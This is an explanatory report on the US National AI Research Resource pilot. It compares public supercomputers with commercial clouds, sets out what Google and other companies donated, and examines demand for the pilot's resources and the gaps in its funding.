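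Universities that rely on their own machines have fallen behind the national laboratories and industry. The *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) found that university clusters' capacity grew by about 18% a year, compared with 43% for the Energy Department's leading systems and 78% for industrial ones. At those rates, capacity would roughly double in five years at universities, while growing sixfold at the national laboratories and eighteenfold in industry. The national laboratories also own their machines, so ownership alone does not explain why universities have lagged, and much of the difference is probably due to funding.

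### Who has an interest in the answer

Most participants in this debate have something at stake. Google sells the services it recommended, and its executive Andrew Moore sat on the task force that considered them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells supercomputers, and Stanzione runs a centre that houses them. Stanford's AI institute, which commissioned the blueprint, received financial and cloud support from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Ho's laboratory received cloud credits from all three. The blueprint's conclusion that clouds cost more in the long run went against those donors' interests, which makes it somewhat more credible.

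Google sells cloud services, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Its case for portable software holds up well, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which would gain from a different system, also wanted open-source software and protection against lock-in. People with no cloud services to sell have also recommended commercial clouds. For example, Dakota Cary of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed that NAIRR provide computing through CloudBank.

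Google's argument about cost is weaker. The company was right that building a new platform would require a huge investment, but it did not show that renting would be cheaper, and the evidence suggests that renting usually isn't cheaper when machines are busy. Its claims about security and energy efficiency are plausible compared with a small university computer room, but less obviously true compared with a national laboratory, which also operates at large scale.

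Commercial interests could do more harm once a programme is running, when officials decide which services to buy and who may use them. Ho and colleagues recommended barring anyone with a conflict of interest involving a NAIRR vendor from helping to review requests for computing time. This would limit companies' influence while still letting the programme use their products.

### What governments chose

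The United States chose a mixture of the two in the NAIRR pilot, which offers time on public machines, including those at the Texas centre, alongside cloud services and other resources from companies. The pilot therefore resembles the Stanford blueprint more than Google's plan, although companies donate most of their share instead of selling it to the government at a negotiated price.

Japan and Canada both invested in public machines. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, had a six-year budget of about $1 billion and more than 150,000 processors, according to Ho and colleagues. It uses general-purpose processors instead of GPUs, so it is less suited to training large AI models than its size suggests.

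Canada's system is closer to what NAIRR is meant to be, because it serves researchers in every field. Compute Canada considered renting, decided it would cost too much, and spent about C$125 million on four new university-based systems between 2015 and 2019. In 2018 it asked for another C$61 million for operations, a third of it for support, training and outreach. About 16,000 researchers used the network, and every eligible academic could get a basic amount of computing without a full review.

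Demand still far exceeded the machines' capacity. Compute Canada estimated it would need about C$90 million a year for five years to catch up.

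## What Google has contributed and how far donations go

Companies donate much of the newest technology in the NAIRR pilot, whereas Canada's government paid for its researchers' machines. Researchers in the pilot therefore get what each company chooses to give, and Google chose to give software and data. NSF lists four contributions from Google: licences for Colab notebooks, public resources from Kaggle, help with competitions and with red teaming, and a copy of Data Commons placed alongside the pilot's computers.

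### What researchers can do with Google's gift

Colab lets people write code in a web browser and run it on Google's computers, so a student with an ordinary laptop can analyse a dataset or adapt a small model without installing anything. Anyone can use a basic version free, and a paid licence adds faster chips and longer sessions. Colab suits courses and early experiments better than long training runs.

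Kaggle is a Google-owned website where people share datasets, trained models and code. Google agreed to connect its public resources to the pilot, which should let researchers use a Kaggle dataset on a pilot machine without first downloading and transferring it. Kaggle also hosts competitions, in which an organiser publishes a problem and the site scores each team's answers. Red teaming means attacking a model to test it, for example by trying to make it reveal private data.

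The copy of Data Commons fulfils part of Google's 2021 offer to put the database in every cloud that NAIRR used. An asthma researcher could combine county figures on health, income and pollution on the same system that runs the analysis. Google Public Sector's *Cloud GPU / TPU Acceleration Program* (2025) also promotes Data Commons as a way to reduce invented facts in language models' output, because a model can retrieve statistics from it.

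Much of this was already free. Anyone can browse Kaggle's public datasets or query Data Commons without NAIRR. The pilot added paid Colab licences, connections to its own machines and some of Google's staff time. NSF's entry for Google includes no general cloud credits or access to Google's TPU chips, which a researcher short of compute would probably want most.

### Signs of delivery and use

There is little public evidence of how much researchers have used these gifts. *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, an NSF article by Bates from the pilot's first year, names Google among the companies whose resources the pilot had matched to researchers. But it credits none of the projects it describes to Google. Those projects used Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vocareum products or public machines. NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 includes an evaluation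 of the pilot, which could eventually show how much researchers used each company's gift.

Google later added cloud computing. In July 2024, UCF Research IT told University of Central Florida researchers that they could apply for Google Cloud funding through the pilot (*Google Cloud funding available via NAIRR pilot for AI-related research*, 2024). The federal CloudBank programme, which had limited funds, managed the awards and handled requests in the order they arrived.

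A September 2025 training presentation, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), listed Google Cloud as "On Pause", along with Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud. All three were still on pause in January 2026, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). Neither presentation gives a reason, but the companies may have provided everything they had promised.

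Researchers may still use Google's cloud through the pilot, but public money pays for it. NSF is funding a new version of CloudBank for five years, and HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, reports that the award has grown from $20 million to about $37 million. ACCESS, NSF's system for allocating research computing, says researchers can spend CloudBank awards, which are made in dollars, with Amazon, Google, IBM or Microsoft. CloudBank is a small version of the multi-cloud service that Google proposed in 2021, and it makes Google a paid supplier as well as a donor.

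### How Google's gift compares with others

NSF's list describes gifts in different units:

| Partner | Main contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million of computing on DGX Cloud, plus software and training | $30 million |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud credits, plus access to models | $20 million in credits |
| OpenAI | Credits for using its models, and ChatGPT accounts | Up to $1.25 million |
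| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU hours, plus storage and staff time | None |
| Amazon | Cloud credits and services for at least 20 projects | None |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 climate researchers | None |
| Google | Colab licences, Kaggle resources, competitions and red teaming, Data Commons | None |

Google's gift has no stated value, so it cannot be ranked by value against the others. It offers less computing power than Nvidia's or Microsoft's, but a Colab licence could be more useful to a teacher than time on a large cluster.

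Even the stated values are hard to compare, because a dollar of credit buys different amounts of computing from different companies. Voltage Park's gift is for time on Nvidia H100 chips. At the specialist clouds' September 2026 prices of $2 to $3.50 an hour, a million hours would cost $2 million to $3.5 million. Microsoft's $20 million is six to ten times that amount, but at the $7 to $11 an hour that the larger clouds charged, it would buy only about two to three times as many hours.

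### Google's own programmes for researchers

Google also supports researchers outside NAIRR, and who chooses them varies from one programme to the next.

Anyone may apply to the TPU Research Cloud, which lends Google's AI chips free for a limited time, and Google itself chooses who gets them. Google still charges for the other cloud services a project uses, and researchers cannot use the free chips through Vertex AI, one of the products Google recommended to the NAIRR Task Force.

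Google also awards cloud credits of up to $5,000 to academics and nonprofit researchers and up to $1,000 to doctoral students. The credits expire after a year, and Google can revoke them. At $7 an hour, $5,000 would rent one H100 for about a month. Applicants generally wait six to eight weeks for a decision, according to Google's *Application guidelines*.

In other cases Google supplies the credits and a university or public body picks the recipients. For example, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, awards its *Google Cloud Credit Grants* partly on how well applications fit its own research priorities. In 2021, Google offered matching credits for a second year to researchers with grants from an NSF programme for minority-serving institutions, so NSF's choice of grant winners determined who could get the credits, according to *Google Cloud and NSF continue support for research at Minority-Serving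 Institutions* (Berlent, 2021).

Google's offer to Europe in October 2026 also leaves the choice of recipients to a public body. The European Commission will select up to 200 researchers through its Resource for AI Science in Europe, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026). They will share $3 million in cloud credits and get access to Google's scientific models, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. With 200 participants, the credits average $15,000 each, enough to rent one H100 for about three months at $7 an hour. The models are probably more valuable than the credits.

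The same month, Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, committed $5 million over three years to Georgia Tech, including $2.25 million in the first year. Georgia Tech will fund 15 research projects, give technical help to about 30 other teams, train more than 300 researchers and faculty, and build at least 15 tools that scientists can reuse on different computing systems (Georgia Tech, 2026). It runs the programme, so it will presumably choose the projects. The grant is closer to NAIRR's purpose than a batch of credits, because it pays for training and support and will build on a supercomputer that NSF funds.

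Google's $40 million commitment to the Genesis Mission is eight times the size of the Georgia Tech grant, but only researchers in the mission can use it.

### Demand for the pilot's resources

The pilot was short of resources from the beginning. When it announced its first 35 projects in May 2024, NSF's director said reviewers had judged about 50 worth supporting but that the pilot did not yet have enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

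Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU hours by the pilot's first annual meeting in early 2025, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes privacy software to the pilot. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the early pilot's supply at about 3.3 million GPU or node hours. (A node is one computer in a cluster and may hold several GPUs.) Even if all those hours were on eight-GPU nodes, requests would have been nearly four times the supply.

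The real gap was probably smaller, because partners added resources after CSET's estimate and some requests must have been excessive or poorly planned. But demand was still large for the pilot. At $2 to $3.50 an hour, 100 million hours would cost $200 million to $350 million, close to the $375 million a year the task force wanted to spend on resources.

The pilot's approval rate is less informative. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. The other 250 or so would include weak proposals, proposals still under review, and good proposals that the pilot could not supply. When a resource runs short, the pilot may also move a project to a different machine or give it less time than requested, and neither counts as a refusal.

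The waiting times quoted to applicants have grown. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the page for the 2024 call at Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, promised a decision by the end of the month to anyone who applied by the 15th. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop were telling applicants to expect an answer within three months, then one to three weeks to set up access. These figures are targets, and actual waits may differ. The pilot has also added a faster route for small trial projects, with a decision promised within two weeks.

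### What donations do well

Donations and existing public machines let NSF start the pilot within months and without a dedicated budget. NSF's 2024 presentation *NAIRR Pilot IIS Office Hours* stated that Congress had not yet appropriated any money for NAIRR.

Companies also supply things that a public computing centre cannot buy and install, such as access to Claude or OpenAI's models. Antypas, who ran the NSF office responsible for the pilot, called the public-private model "VERY advantageous" because it offered a much richer range of resources than public machines alone. She counted 266 projects with resources from federal agencies and 172 with resources from industry; some used both. Researchers had taken up 80% of the partners' resources.

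New donors can also replace old ones. Voltage Park joined after the launch as the 27th outside partner, and the total has since reached 28.

### Where donations fall short

Donated computing runs out, and companies don't have to renew it. When Nvidia's DGX Cloud went on pause, the pilot lost access to its largest corporate gift of computing. The federally funded machines on the pilot's list stayed available during that time. They included about 1,360 H100-class chips, which could supply nearly 12 million GPU hours a year, or 12 times Voltage Park's entire gift. However, NAIRR has to share those chips with other research programmes, and public support is also time-limited. Allen and Taufer note that NSF's current award for ACCESS, which allocates some of the same machines, ends in 2027.

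Donors also decide what their gifts are for. In 2025, Microsoft offered pilot researchers up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drugs, new materials or chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Projects had to run between October 2025 and June 2026. A team studying crop disease, or one that needed two years, would have needed another source of computing. A team that used up its credits would have had to pay Microsoft or move its work.

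Companies also have some say over individual projects. After peer reviewers judge each proposal, a committee with representatives from every resource provider matches the successful ones to resources. Applicants can hide their proposals from the companies only if they ask for government-funded resources alone. This could discourage a researcher who wants to expose flaws in a donor's model, because requesting free access to the model would mean showing the company the plan.

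Donated computing also costs the government money. NSF had to pay the San Diego Supercomputer Center to help research teams set up and run their projects on Nvidia's donated cloud, as UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes.

### Seven million dollars and five hundred million

The NAIRR Operations Center will receive an average of $7 million a year, which covers only coordination. In 2021, Google recommended a budget of $500 million a year, most of which would have paid for computing. If that budget had followed the task force's split, about $75 million a year would have gone to coordination and evaluation, more than ten times the Center's award.

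The other $425 million a year has no single equivalent today. NSF spends heavily on machines that NAIRR can use. Antypas put total funding for the computing facility that includes the Horizon supercomputer at about $457 million, but that money is spread over many years and the facility serves every field of science. The regional hubs share $100 million, and CloudBank's award averages about $7 million a year.

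Donations are too small to fill the gap. Seven partners on NSF's list put a dollar value on their gifts, which come to about $57 million for the whole pilot. The true total is higher because Google, Amazon and many others gave no figure. Even if the seven repeated their gifts every year, they would supply only about 13% of the $425 million.
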